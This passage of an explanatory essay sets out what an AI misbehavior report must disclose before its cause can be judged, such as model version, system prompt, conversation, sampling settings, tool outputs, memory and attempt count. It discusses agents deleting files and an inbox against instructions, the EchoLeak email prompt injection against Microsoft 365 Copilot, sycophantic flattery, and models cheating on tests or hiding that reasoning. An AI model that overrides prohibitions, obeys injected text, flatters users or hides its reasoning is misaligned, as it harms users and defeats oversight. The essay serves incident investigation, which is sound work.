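# What a report of AI misbehavior must disclose before its cause can be judged

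## What it takes to judge the cause of a reported behavior

An AI misbehavior report is anyone's account of an AI system acting against its instructions or its users' interests outside a planned experiment. Many of these reports concern agents, AI systems that run commands, edit files or send email as well as write text. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 180,000 transcripts from the social network X for a March 2026 study. They identified nearly 700 incidents from the six months to March 2026, including cases where coding agents deleted production databases or users' files against instructions. Even an honest post about such an incident can leave readers unable to tell why it happened.

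Take a hypothetical case, the folder report. A user writes that she told her coding agent not to delete a folder, `old_data`, and that an hour later the agent deleted it anyway. She attaches a screenshot with her instruction at the top and the agent's apology at the bottom. At least six explanations fit:

- The model itself: training left it with a tendency to override prohibitions when a task seems to call for it.
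- The system prompt, meaning the instructions that the developer or operator places ahead of the user's words: a line in it tells the agent to leave no unused files behind.
- An earlier instruction: before the prohibition, the user had asked the agent to remove everything the tests don't need, and she never withdrew the request.
- A stale memory note: in a session three weeks ago the agent saved a note that `old_data` is a duplicate and safe to remove.
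- A misleading tool output: the agent listed the folder's contents, lacked permission to read them, and got back an empty list.
- A lucky draw (unlucky, for the user): on the same input the same model would have spared the folder 99 times in 100.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent named OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then, in the words Fortune (2026) quotes, watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost the instruction when its software condensed a long session, though the natural reading is that the model disregarded her. Whether Yue's explanation could be right depends on how these systems produce their output.

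### From context to output

A language model is a large mathematical function. Developers set its parameters, called weights, during training and normally leave them fixed while people use the model. The function takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the output is complete. The context is all the text the function receives, including text the user never saw.

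An agent adds a loop. A scaffold, the software around the model, assembles the context, carries out the commands in the model's output and puts the results back into the context as more text. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes such a run as a chain of actions and tool results, where each action is a random draw from the model given its exact state at that step: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. For any single output, the dependence comes to

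$$y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \theta, c, s, e)$$

Here $y$ is the output, which may be a sentence or a command to delete a folder, and $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". Four things determine the distribution $P$.

The weights are $\theta$. A product name doesn't identify them, since a vendor can put new weights behind an old name.

The context is $c$. *KVMem* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a coding agent's context as workspace instructions, recent dialogue, file contents, tool outputs, retrieved notes and summaries of older history.

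The sampling settings are $s$, of which temperature, $T$, is the best known. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that leads to sparing the folder and one that leads to deleting it, and the sparing token scores two points higher. At $T = 1$ the software draws the deleting token about 12% of the time, and at $T = 0.5$ about 2%, with the same weights and context. Top-p, another common setting, removes the least likely tokens before the draw; Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as the typical threshold. A random seed, where the provider offers one, fixes the result of the draw.

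The serving software and the hardware under it are $e$, the easiest term to forget. Outputs can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies the number and version of the graphics processors as further causes, and describes how small rounding differences in early tokens grow into different chains of reasoning. Engineers can remove this variation.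 LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that repeats an output exactly from a seed, even above temperature 0, at an average slowdown of about 34%.

### Why a complete context screens off the past

The past has no symbol of its own in the formula. Whatever happened earlier in the session, or in a previous one, acts on the model's output only as text inside $c$. Write $H$ for everything that has happened so far, and the point becomes

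$$P(y \mid \theta, c, s, e, H) = P(y \mid \theta, c, s, e)$$

Philosophers of probability say that $c$ screens off $H$, meaning that a reader who has the context and the other three terms learns nothing more from the history. The user may have repeated her prohibition four times that morning, but if none of that text was in the context when the model produced the delete command, her prohibition did nothing to prevent the command.

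When a session outgrows the context window, the maximum length of text that the model accepts, the model's context can no longer hold the full history. The scaffold then usually has a model write a summary and continues with that in place of the older text. Engineers call this context compaction. In the notation of *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the reply is $M(H \oplus x)$, the model $M$ applied to the history $H$ with the user's new input $x$ joined on. After compaction, a shorter $\hat{H} = C(H)$ replaces $H$ in every later reply. The full record may well survive on disk. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that agents can and do keep it while sending only the compacted version to the model. Chai and colleagues conclude that, because compaction loses information, two different histories can have the same summary, $C(H_1) = C(H_2)$, and the model cannot recover the difference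 from the summary alone.

Let $H_1$ be the session in which the user forbade the deletion and $H_2$ one in which she never mentioned `old_data`. If the summary omits the prohibition and the two sessions are otherwise alike, the model receives identical text in both and is equally likely to delete `old_data`. The screenshot shows that the user typed the instruction, but not whether it was still in the context an hour later.

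Compaction often drops prohibitions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models on long software tasks in one fixed scaffold. On average, the first summary left out about one of a task's three rules against cheating, and by the tenth, about two were missing. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by re-reading its files, but a prohibition typically exists only in the context. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which constraints such as a ban on deleting emails before the user confirms survived compaction about 17% of the time, though that test used mostly smaller open models and simulated the compaction.

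The argument also implies that a reader doesn't need to know how the context was produced. If the stale memory note was in the context, its text is enough to explain its effect on the output. Who wrote the note three weeks ago, and why, matters for repairing the memory system but not for judging the deletion.

Judging the cause of an agent's behavior is harder because its run contains many outputs, each with its own context. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to comply, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier. Likewise, if the model wrote a plan at step 12 that included clearing out `old_data`, that plan was in its context at step 15 and made the delete command very likely. Disclosing only the context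 at step 15 would show that the agent deleted the folder because it had planned to, without explaining why it made that plan.

### Where the visible record falls short

Screening off holds for the context the model received and the weights that ran. A user can copy only what her screen shows, and four things commonly keep it from showing exactly which context and weights were used.

The most familiar hidden influence on a model's behavior is text the user can't see, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, and the model's own earlier reasoning. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one cause was a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for more than an hour. Users could not have found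 this bug by reading their own messages. A newer difficulty arises with the system that Chai and colleagues built, which stores the model's internal state from old text and loads selected blocks back in. That state also depends on whatever text came before each block, so words that appear nowhere in the current prompt, and would be missing from a log of its text, can still influence the output.

Routing changes $\theta$ or $e$. A service can send a request to a different model from the one the user selected, or to the same model on differently configured servers. Anthropic reported that in August 2025 its software sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so a user who was sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. Some people had persistent problems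 while others saw normal performance, and their reports contradicted each other.

Output filters can block or alter $y$ after it is sampled and before it reaches the user or a tool. If a filter had removed a warning that the model wrote before deleting the folder, the user would report in good faith that the agent gave no warning.

Providers also change their servers without changing the model's name. In the same weeks of 2025, a compiler bug made part of Anthropic's token selection return wrong results for certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

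The formula also covers only the output, and a missing folder is a consequence of an output. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the state of the environment from the history that the agent receives. The distinction matters for blame because a command to empty a scratch directory can be harmless on one machine and destructive on another where a link inside that directory points to `old_data`.

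### Causes and confounders

To say that the memory note caused the deletion is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the note and with everything else the same. A cause is a factor that makes a difference in that comparison. Since outputs are random draws, the comparison is between two probabilities. With $D$ for the deletion and $c'$ for the same context minus the note,

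$$\text{effect of the note} = P(D \mid \theta, c, s, e) - P(D \mid \theta, c', s, e)$$

If the note raises the chance of deletion from 1% to 40%, it causes most of the deletions that follow it. If it raises the chance only from 39% to 40%, it has almost no effect, even if it looks like the cause in the log.

An event can have several causes in this sense. Suppose the deletion happens only when the summary has dropped the prohibition and the note also calls the folder a duplicate. Removing either factor prevents the deletion, so each appears fully responsible, and their separate effects add up to about twice the total. Shah divides the effect in such cases using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all combinations of the others. Here it assigns half to each factor. Someone trying to prevent a repeat may care less about this split than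 about which factor they can change. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that one data leak can have both a system cause (the scaffold failed to filter its inputs) and a contextual cause (a web page contained malicious text), and that different people can fix each.

Changing exactly one factor can also be difficult. If the agent had earlier renamed the folder to `tmp`, deleting that step from the text without restoring the folder's old name creates a situation that would not occur in a real run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have an investigator either restart from before the renaming or change the text and the files together.

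A confounder is a factor that influences the behavior and that people mistake for, or mix with, the suspected cause. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic shipped its Opus 4.7 model and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. A user who upgraded that day and got worse code could reasonably have blamed the new model. When Anthropic later removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each, one evaluation showed that the added line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. The new model may still have caused some complaints, but the line lowered performance independently of the upgrade.

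Large samples have the same problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 24,000 agent runs from a safety benchmark and found that replies from outside services carried the malicious content in 84.9% of successful attacks. This doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to that channel, because 84.6% of the labeled tasks used it. Adjusted for the type of behavior and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference.

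In the folder report, each of the six explanations could confound the other five. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript alone whether something caused the behavior or merely accompanied it. That takes a counterfactual replay, in which someone runs the same model again on the recorded inputs with one of them changed.

### Four claims that one report can make

People who share the folder report may be asserting any of four things, and the evidence they need grows with each.

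Occurrence is the claim that the reported behavior happened. Establishing it requires the part of the conversation that contains the instruction, the command the agent issued and the tool's response. Together, these rule out other explanations, such as a synchronization program having removed the folder. The agent's apology is weak evidence because it is another sampled output, produced just after the user accused the agent, and a model can apologize for something it didn't do.

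Attribution is the claim that a particular factor caused the behavior. To judge that claim, the reader needs the model version, the sampling settings and the complete context at the step where the run turned towards deletion, because any gap leaves room for another explanation. The reader also needs a comparison with the suspected factor changed. A single successful rerun isn't enough, since the agent might have left the folder alone on a second try anyway. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore calls for a paired placebo, so that a diagnosis isn't credited with a recovery that would have happened without it.

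A claim about frequency, or how often the behavior happens, requires many runs on the same input and the number of attempts behind the reported one. If the chance of deletion is 2% per run, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, from $1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50}$, and can then post a genuine log. A company with records of all its users' sessions could count deletions without knowing their causes, but an outside reader with a single report cannot. Monthly incident totals don't give a rate either, because they rise when more people run agents, even if each run is as safe as before.

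Generality is the claim that the behavior also occurs in other settings. For example, "This model ignores prohibitions" covers other folders, wordings, scaffolds, and system prompts. Even a perfect record of one session describes only one setting, so the claim needs trials in several.

### The seven fields

Seven pieces of information cover most of what a reader outside the company could use:

1. The exact model version identifies the weights that produced the output, more precisely than a product name does.
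2. The system prompt is the text that the developer or operator put in the context ahead of the user's words.
3. The full conversation is every message in the session, in order, with any summary that replaced earlier messages.
4. The sampling settings are the parameters, such as temperature and random seed, that govern how the software draws each token.
5. The tool calls and outputs are the commands that the agent issued and the text that came back.
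6. The memory state is the stored notes or summaries from earlier sessions that the scaffold can put into the context.
7. The attempt count is how many outputs someone generated from the same input before reporting one.

In the formula, the model version gives $\theta$ and the sampling settings give $s$. The system prompt, conversation, tool record and memory state make up most of $c$. The attempt count has no symbol because it describes how a person chose among draws. None of these seven items gives $e$ or shows what an output filter removed, and users generally can't see either. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep logs for each scaffold component, including guardrails, and change logs for every new version, and give them to investigators on request.

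## The case for disclosing every input

Leaving a single input out of the folder report can make a rerun misleading. Suppose the operator's system prompt does contain the line about leaving no unused files, and the line raises the chance of deletion from 1% to 40%. A reader who has every input except that prompt reruns the agent ten times. Her method is sound, but without the line she has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletion, in which case she will probably conclude that the user made a mistake or had bad luck. With the line in place, the chance of ten runs without a deletion would be about 0.6%.

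A report should be complete enough for an outsider to rerun, because the people who hold the records are often the people whose product is in question. Ezell and colleagues point out that when incident data stay inside a company, nobody else can check its analysis, and the company has poor incentives to share some of its findings. The company may not know the cause either. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flattering and too ready to agree with users. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce the behavior.

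Someone also has to record the inputs before anyone knows they'll be needed. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain. They warn that manipulated text may sit in the context only briefly and leave no trace after the incident, so they want the full context stored in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

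Both groups distinguish what a company should record from what it should publish, and neither asks companies to post everything online. Ezell and colleagues accept redacted logs in the report itself. The case for disclosing every input takes their account of what investigators need and applies it to outside readers too.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from accident investigation. Aviation investigators use a scheme that traces an accident back from a pilot's unsafe act, through the conditions and supervision that preceded it, to the organization's processes. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar chain for AI agents, with three kinds of cause.

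System factors are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold, which stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. Contextual factors vary with each use and include how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. One example is a customer-support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice whenever a rate limit blocks the lookup.

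Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent uses its inputs. Ezell and colleagues sort them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, without implying that agents have human-like minds. In the folder report, the agent might have overlooked the prohibition (observation), taken it to cover only the top level of the folder (understanding), ranked the cleanup request above it (decision-making), or written a delete command that matched more files than it intended (action execution).

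Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but in this framework they arise from system and contextual factors. A report that "the agent ignored my instruction" therefore describes an error but not its cause. The line between system and contextual factors can be unclear, and Ezell and colleagues advise classifying a factor in whichever way best helps someone find a fix.

A table by Ezell and colleagues links 18 kinds of information to the causes each can reveal. System prompts, scaffold logs and change logs can reveal system factors. User prompts, external information such as web pages, and everything about the tools can reveal contextual factors. Only five kinds can reveal cognitive errors: the model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, log metadata such as timestamps, the system configuration (version, temperature, seeds), and access to the system itself. They mark the last two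 as mainly useful for reconstructing an incident. Under this scheme, someone who wants to show that the agent misread an instruction has to rely on the agent's output or rerun the agent.

The table is too strict in giving user prompts no role in revealing cognitive errors, since nobody can show that an agent misread an instruction without having the instruction. The ticks seem to mark only where a cause would show up, and a reader needs more than that to diagnose it.

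A model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers, can suggest an explanation for its misbehavior but can't settle it. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. They also cite evidence that a trace doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and that models penalized in training for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide that reasoning.

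Ezell and colleagues want the report itself to include the exact versions of the model and the system around it, runtime details such as temperature and random seeds, and links to any public documentation, archived as it stood at the time. For each tool, they ask for its name and version, the actions it allows, the information it can reach and the access it requires. They also want a redacted copy of the activity log, the record of everything that went into and came out of the agent's components.

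### What outsiders could conclude about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and when Copilot later drew on that email, the instructions led the underlying model to reveal confidential data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11.

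The official record is very short. GCVE (2025) carries an entry from a public catalog of software vulnerabilities that describes the flaw in one sentence, as a command injection that lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The entry has a hyphen in place of the affected version. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy, has the same sentence and hyphen, along with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Only Microsoft runs Copilot, so customers have no version to look up, and the entry doesn't identify the model, prompt or filter in place.

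From public information, Ezell and colleagues could draw a conclusion of each kind:

- On the system side, the scaffold failed to filter the malicious input and failed to stop confidential data from going to an untrusted party. How the scaffold's defenses worked, and where their limits lay, stayed unknown.
- On the contextual side, an attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read. Which wordings would trigger the failure remained poorly characterized.
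- On the cognitive side, either Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it did distinguish them and complied anyway. Public information couldn't settle which.

The right repair depends on whether the model could tell the email's text from the user's. If it couldn't, Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly. If it could but obeyed both, clearer marking would do little, and the model would need training to give instructions from outside text less weight. To decide between these explanations, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They'd also want the change log for the defenses and the patch, because an outsider can't otherwise tell whether Microsoft removed the cause or blocked one way of exploiting it.

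EchoLeak was in some ways an easy case. Researchers built the attack, so people outside Microsoft knew exactly what the email contained. Most users know less about what their agent has read. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed agent events, classifies EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Its statistics omit the performance of safeguards because too few sources covered it. The example is limited as evidence for full disclosure because Ezell and colleagues never obtained the logs. It shows which questions stay open without the logs, but not that the logs would have answered them.

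### The five inputs in turn

#### Model version

If a report omits the model version, a rerun may fail only because the vendor has replaced the weights behind the product name. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for medical studies of language models, notes that a chat interface advertising "gpt-4o" may be running any of three snapshots, dated May, August and November 2024, and may switch between them without notice.

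A usable entry for a model gives a dated identifier and the date of use. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, a study of emergency patients, lists "GPT-5 (version 2025-08-07)", accessed through Microsoft's Azure service between August 17 and 23, 2025. For a model that users download and run themselves, Park and colleagues ask for the source of the weights and the commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of a software repository. A report on an agent also needs an entry for its scaffold.

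The provider holds this information, and customers who call a model through a programming interface can often choose the dated version. People using a chat window usually can't. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* compared answers from five public chatbots on May 28 and 29, 2026. The model behind each name, the routing, the temperature and the seed couldn't be verified, so the paper treats names such as "Gemini-3.5-flash" as display labels and limits its conclusions to the responses collected. A user in the same position can at least record the label and the time.

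#### System prompt

The rival explanation is that the operator asked for the behavior, deliberately or by accident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change in the system prompt. Ezell and colleagues also quote an instruction that Anthropic added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt in September 2024, telling Claude never to call news from after its training data ended unverified or a rumor when users asked about it. A user who tested Claude with an invented news story that autumn could easily have concluded that the model was gullible, when the prompt had barred it from calling the story unverified.

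The report must include the full system prompt as the model received it, including the tool descriptions. A label like "standard coding prompt" isn't enough, because one added line about the length of text between tool calls measurably lowered Claude Code's performance. If there was no system prompt, as can happen when a developer calls a model directly, the reporter should write "none", since a blank could also mean that they didn't know.

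Operators have the prompt and users usually don't, except for any instruction files they wrote for their own projects. Some companies publish their prompts, as Anthropic does for its chat products. But Park and colleagues warn that hidden prompts often contain elements that tailor responses to the individual user and can change without notice, so the published text may differ from the text in a user's context.

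#### Conversation

A full conversation lets the reader check whether the user's words led to the behavior. In the folder report, the user had earlier asked the agent to remove everything the tests don't need. Other requests are ambiguous. Ezell and colleagues contrast "a concise summary", which people can reasonably read in different ways, with a summary of three sentences. The conversation also shows whether a compaction summary had replaced the prohibition before the deletion.

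Paraphrasing a prompt can lose wording that affects the output. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study that used LI-RADS, a scale for liver findings, in which changing "Calculate the LI-RADS category" to "Determine the LI-RADS category" produced substantially different outputs. They ask researchers to provide prompts that a reader can copy, paste and run. By that standard, a misbehavior report must include every message as text and in order, with any summary placed where it took effect. A screenshot of the first and last messages omits the ones in between, which are the most likely to matter.

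The user has what she typed and what appeared on her screen. The company that runs the agent can see everything that goes in and out, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the company may choose not to collect or store the inputs, to respect users' privacy. A conversation identifier is a partial substitute for the inputs. Users can include one when they send feedback to OpenAI, which can then find the matching logs, but other readers can't use it to see those logs.

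#### Tool calls and outputs

Reports often describe what an agent did with a tool but omit what the tool returned, which can clear the model of blame. An agent that deleted the folder `old_data` acted on false information if the tool had returned an empty list, but not if it had returned a list of the 4,000 files inside.

Pustozerova and colleagues list several ways a tool step can go wrong, including a malfunctioning tool, the wrong choice of tool, incorrect arguments and a bad order of calls. A harmless tool can also do damage when someone else's text has hijacked the agent that calls it. A summary such as "The agent checked the folder first" fits nearly all of these cases, so to tell them apart the reader needs each command with its exact arguments, each response verbatim with any error code, and the tool's version.

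A complete entry needs both the tool's raw output and the text the scaffold passed to the model whenever the two differ. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffold doesn't show it all the error messages in the terminal. The terminal's log would then contain errors that the model never received.

When a coding agent runs on the user's own computer, much of this record may be on her disk. When an agent uses online services, the record is scattered because, as Chan and colleagues note, a tool provider knows only about the calls to its own service. A flight-booking site would have a record of the purchase but not of the instruction that led to it.

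#### Memory state

The reader needs the memory state to judge whether something from an earlier session, such as a stale note or one that an attacker planted, led to the behavior. The entry has to show memory as it was when the agent acted, because many agents can edit their own notes. After deleting `old_data`, the agent might well have removed the note that called it a duplicate. A user who exported the memory the next morning would find nothing suspicious and rule out the real cause.

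Pustozerova and colleagues propose a workable rule. If a memory or data source has version numbers and the agent can't write to it, the log needs only the version number. Otherwise, the log needs the full contents. They also want changes to memory recorded in a tamper-resistant form, because an attacker who can plant a note may also be able to erase it.

Memory may sit in files on the user's machine or in the provider's database, where she might see a list of notes but not which ones the scaffold loaded. Memory is simplest to report when there is none. In the stroke study, researchers cleared the conversation history and the system context before every request, which excludes influence from earlier patients' cases. In the comparison of five chatbots, researchers used new accounts but left the memory and personalization features at their default settings, so they had less control over what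 carried over.

### What the security experts add, and what their table omits

Pustozerova and colleagues built on Ezell and colleagues' framework, which they found lacked three kinds of information that matter when someone attacks an agent. The first is a record of reads from and writes to memory, to detect tampering. The second is who delegated what to whom, and where one component trusted another, to locate the origin of a breach. The third is the structure of any multi-agent system and the messages inside it, because an incident can arise from interactions between components that each worked as designed. Their table has 17 elements, covering the agent's course of action, its capabilities and its subcomponents.

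The delegation chain would matter in the folder report if the main agent had passed the cleanup to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context. If the main agent's message was only "tidy the project", the model that issued the delete command never received the prohibition, yet a complete log of the user's conversation with the main agent would make that model look disobedient. The table also lists the identity under which an agent acted. An agent that uses the user's own permissions can delete whatever she can, while one with a separate identity may have had rights that nobody meant to give it.

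Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish theoretical autonomy, what the design allows the agent to do without asking, from effective autonomy, what it did without asking during the incident. Their spectrum runs from a person approving insecure code that an agent wrote to a person letting the agent run continuously and execute the insecure code itself. The product in the folder report might be designed to require confirmation for every deletion, but the user might have switched confirmations off that morning, or left them on and clicked "approve" without reading. A report that mentioned only the design would be misleading in either case.

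The table has no row for the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings or the number of attempts. The text partly covers the system prompt, since it belongs to the full context that Pustozerova and colleagues want stored. The other three are missing from their list, although they ask for the versions of tools and protocols and name reproduction as one possible purpose of reporting.

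A report that follows the table could let an investigator trace a malicious instruction from an email through a sub-agent to a payment, which is what a security team wants to know first. But she couldn't rerun the agent, because she wouldn't know which weights to use or how the software sampled tokens. She also couldn't tell whether the attack worked on the first attempt or the two-hundredth, and those are very different vulnerabilities. If the report doesn't name the model, it is hard to tell whether a later model fixed the problem.

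The scheme may omit the model because Pustozerova and colleagues call it preliminary and propose it as an extension of existing reporting forms, some of which already cover the model. For example, the template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) puts an asterisk beside both model name and model version. Even so, someone has to combine the scheme with such a form, and a reporter who used only the scheme's 17 elements would leave out the model, which is the first thing an outsider needs for a rerun.

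### A checklist from medicine

Medical researchers met a simpler form of this problem when they began publishing studies of how accurately chatbots answer clinical questions. Park and colleagues published a checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, in 2024 and extended it in December 2025 to cover models that researchers access through programming interfaces or run themselves. Its eight categories cover details such as the model's version, access date and executable prompts, as well as any hidden system prompts and memory between sessions that the researcher knows of.

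Park and colleagues pay particular attention to sessions, because each answer in a chat window depends on the earlier exchanges. They ask whether the researchers entered their questions together, one after another in a single dialogue, or as independent calls. They also ask for the temperature, the number of attempts at each question and the rule for combining the answers. A model that gets a diagnosis right once in five tries passes if any correct answer counts but fails under a majority vote. Someone who regenerates a reply until it turns hostile and posts only that one is likewise letting a single result count, without disclosing it.

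Set against the seven fields, the three lists complement each other:

| Field | Ezell and colleagues, in the report | Pustozerova and colleagues, in their table | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version of model and system | No row | Yes, with access date |
| System prompt | Through redacted logs | No row (the text asks for the full context) | When known |
| Full conversation | Through redacted logs | Full message history | Full representative prompts, and how the researchers submitted them |
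| Sampling settings | Temperature, seeds | No row | Temperature and similar settings |
| Tool calls and outputs | Tool details, and outputs that reveal no user information | Exact calls, arguments and responses | No item |
| Memory state | No separate item | All data read and written | Memory between sessions, when known |
| Attempt count | No item | No row | Yes |

MI-CLEAR-LLM's purpose explains the blank for tools, since a model that answers quiz questions seldom runs commands. It is more surprising that only the researchers who study planned experiments ask for the number of attempts, because leaving it out is most likely to mislead in unplanned reports, where people post their most striking result.

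Radiology studies of large language models often omit these details. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 such studies published between November 30, 2022 and the end of 2024. Every study named its model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% the date of access, 41.1% the full prompts and 22.8% the number of attempts. The review gives the share that reported temperature and related settings as 16.7% in its abstract and 13.8% in its main text.

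Publishing a checklist had no visible benefit at first. Suh and colleagues found that the share of studies reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after a related checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, appeared on July 25, 2024. But this was an early test, because the later group covers only about five months and researchers had probably finished many of those studies before they could have read the new guidance. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) came out in February 2026, too late for Suh and colleagues' review to cover.

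The radiologists planned their experiments, chose their inputs and faced peer review. A user who has just lost a folder has none of those advantages, and if asked to write down seven fields from memory, she will probably manage two or three. Outsiders will get complete inputs only if software records them as the agent runs.

### Long, costly and scattered records

One objection to keeping such records is their size, which is partly due to storing the same text many times. Pustozerova and colleagues want an agent's context for the whole run, along with reasoning, memory changes and messages between agents, and the context grows at every step. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, storing the whole context at every step takes about 20 million tokens. Storing only the additions takes 200,000 tokens, roughly a megabyte of text. A program can rebuild any step's context from the additions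 as long as the log also marks each point where the scaffold summarized or dropped something. Rerunning an agent that acts on files, databases and web pages also requires copies of them as they stood at each moment, which would take far more room.

Engineers are already building software to record an agent's inputs. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder meant to capture what crossed the network, rather than what a framework logged, and to make runs replayable. Its documentation labels each capability as working, experimental, planned or a future design, so it is better evidence that engineers consider such a recorder feasible than that they have finished building one. A recorder on the user's side also cannot capture changes to the weights and routing of the models that an agent calls, which the document acknowledges can happen without notice.

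Ezell and colleagues answer the cost objection with time limits and priorities. Developers would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They would keep logs longer where an incident is more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. The report would contain the smaller, redacted set.

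A harder objection to answer is that no single party holds the whole record. In the folder report, the provider knows the weights, the operator has the system prompt, the user has her files and settings, and an outside service may have the response that misled the agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for diagnostic details, such as permissions and installed software, either in advance or at the time of the incident, as many software packages already do. This would combine the user's part of the record with the developer's, if she agrees and the developer still has its part. It would not help with approved business customers whose contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic provide for zero data retention, under which the company stores no inputs or outputs by default. Ezell and colleagues concede that a fuller investigation may not be possible in those cases.

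Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that a component might have to meet tamper-resistant reporting requirements before it is allowed in an agent or its environment. An agent could not then use a tool that kept no usable record. Their open problems include how to enforce this and how long before and after an incident the logging should run. They also leave open which fields should be mandatory, and warn that too heavy an administrative burden could itself cause failures. Neither paper estimates what complete logging would cost.

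## The case for short forms, and what incident databases collect

Each required field makes a reporter more likely to give up. The user in the folder report has already lost her files and gains little by filing, and the information for most of the seven fields is in places she may never have opened. If each extra required field drove away 5% of the people still filling in the form, a form with 30 required fields would collect about 29% as many reports as a form with 6. The 5% is an illustration, since the real loss for AI reports seems to be unmeasured, but any steady loss compounds the same way.

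The people who give up also differ from the people who finish. A developer who calls a model through a programming interface usually wrote the system prompt and chose the temperature, so she can report both. A form that required the system prompt would turn away most people who use a company's chat app, and the remaining reports would mainly cover developers' use of models.

Companies can't make up for lost reports by monitoring their own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. A provider's monitors have even less to detect when a folder goes missing from someone's laptop.

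The number of reports matters because some causes are rare even among incidents. Suppose a bug in one version of one file-listing tool accounts for 2% of all folder deletions. Among 20 fully documented reports, there is only a 33% chance that even one involves the bug. Among 500 short reports, the expected number is ten, and the chance of at least three is above 99%. Three similar reports may be enough for someone to investigate. But this works only if each short report names the tool. If all 500 read only "my agent deleted my folder", nobody can pick out the ten or so that share this cause.

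### How FLARE-AI shortens the form

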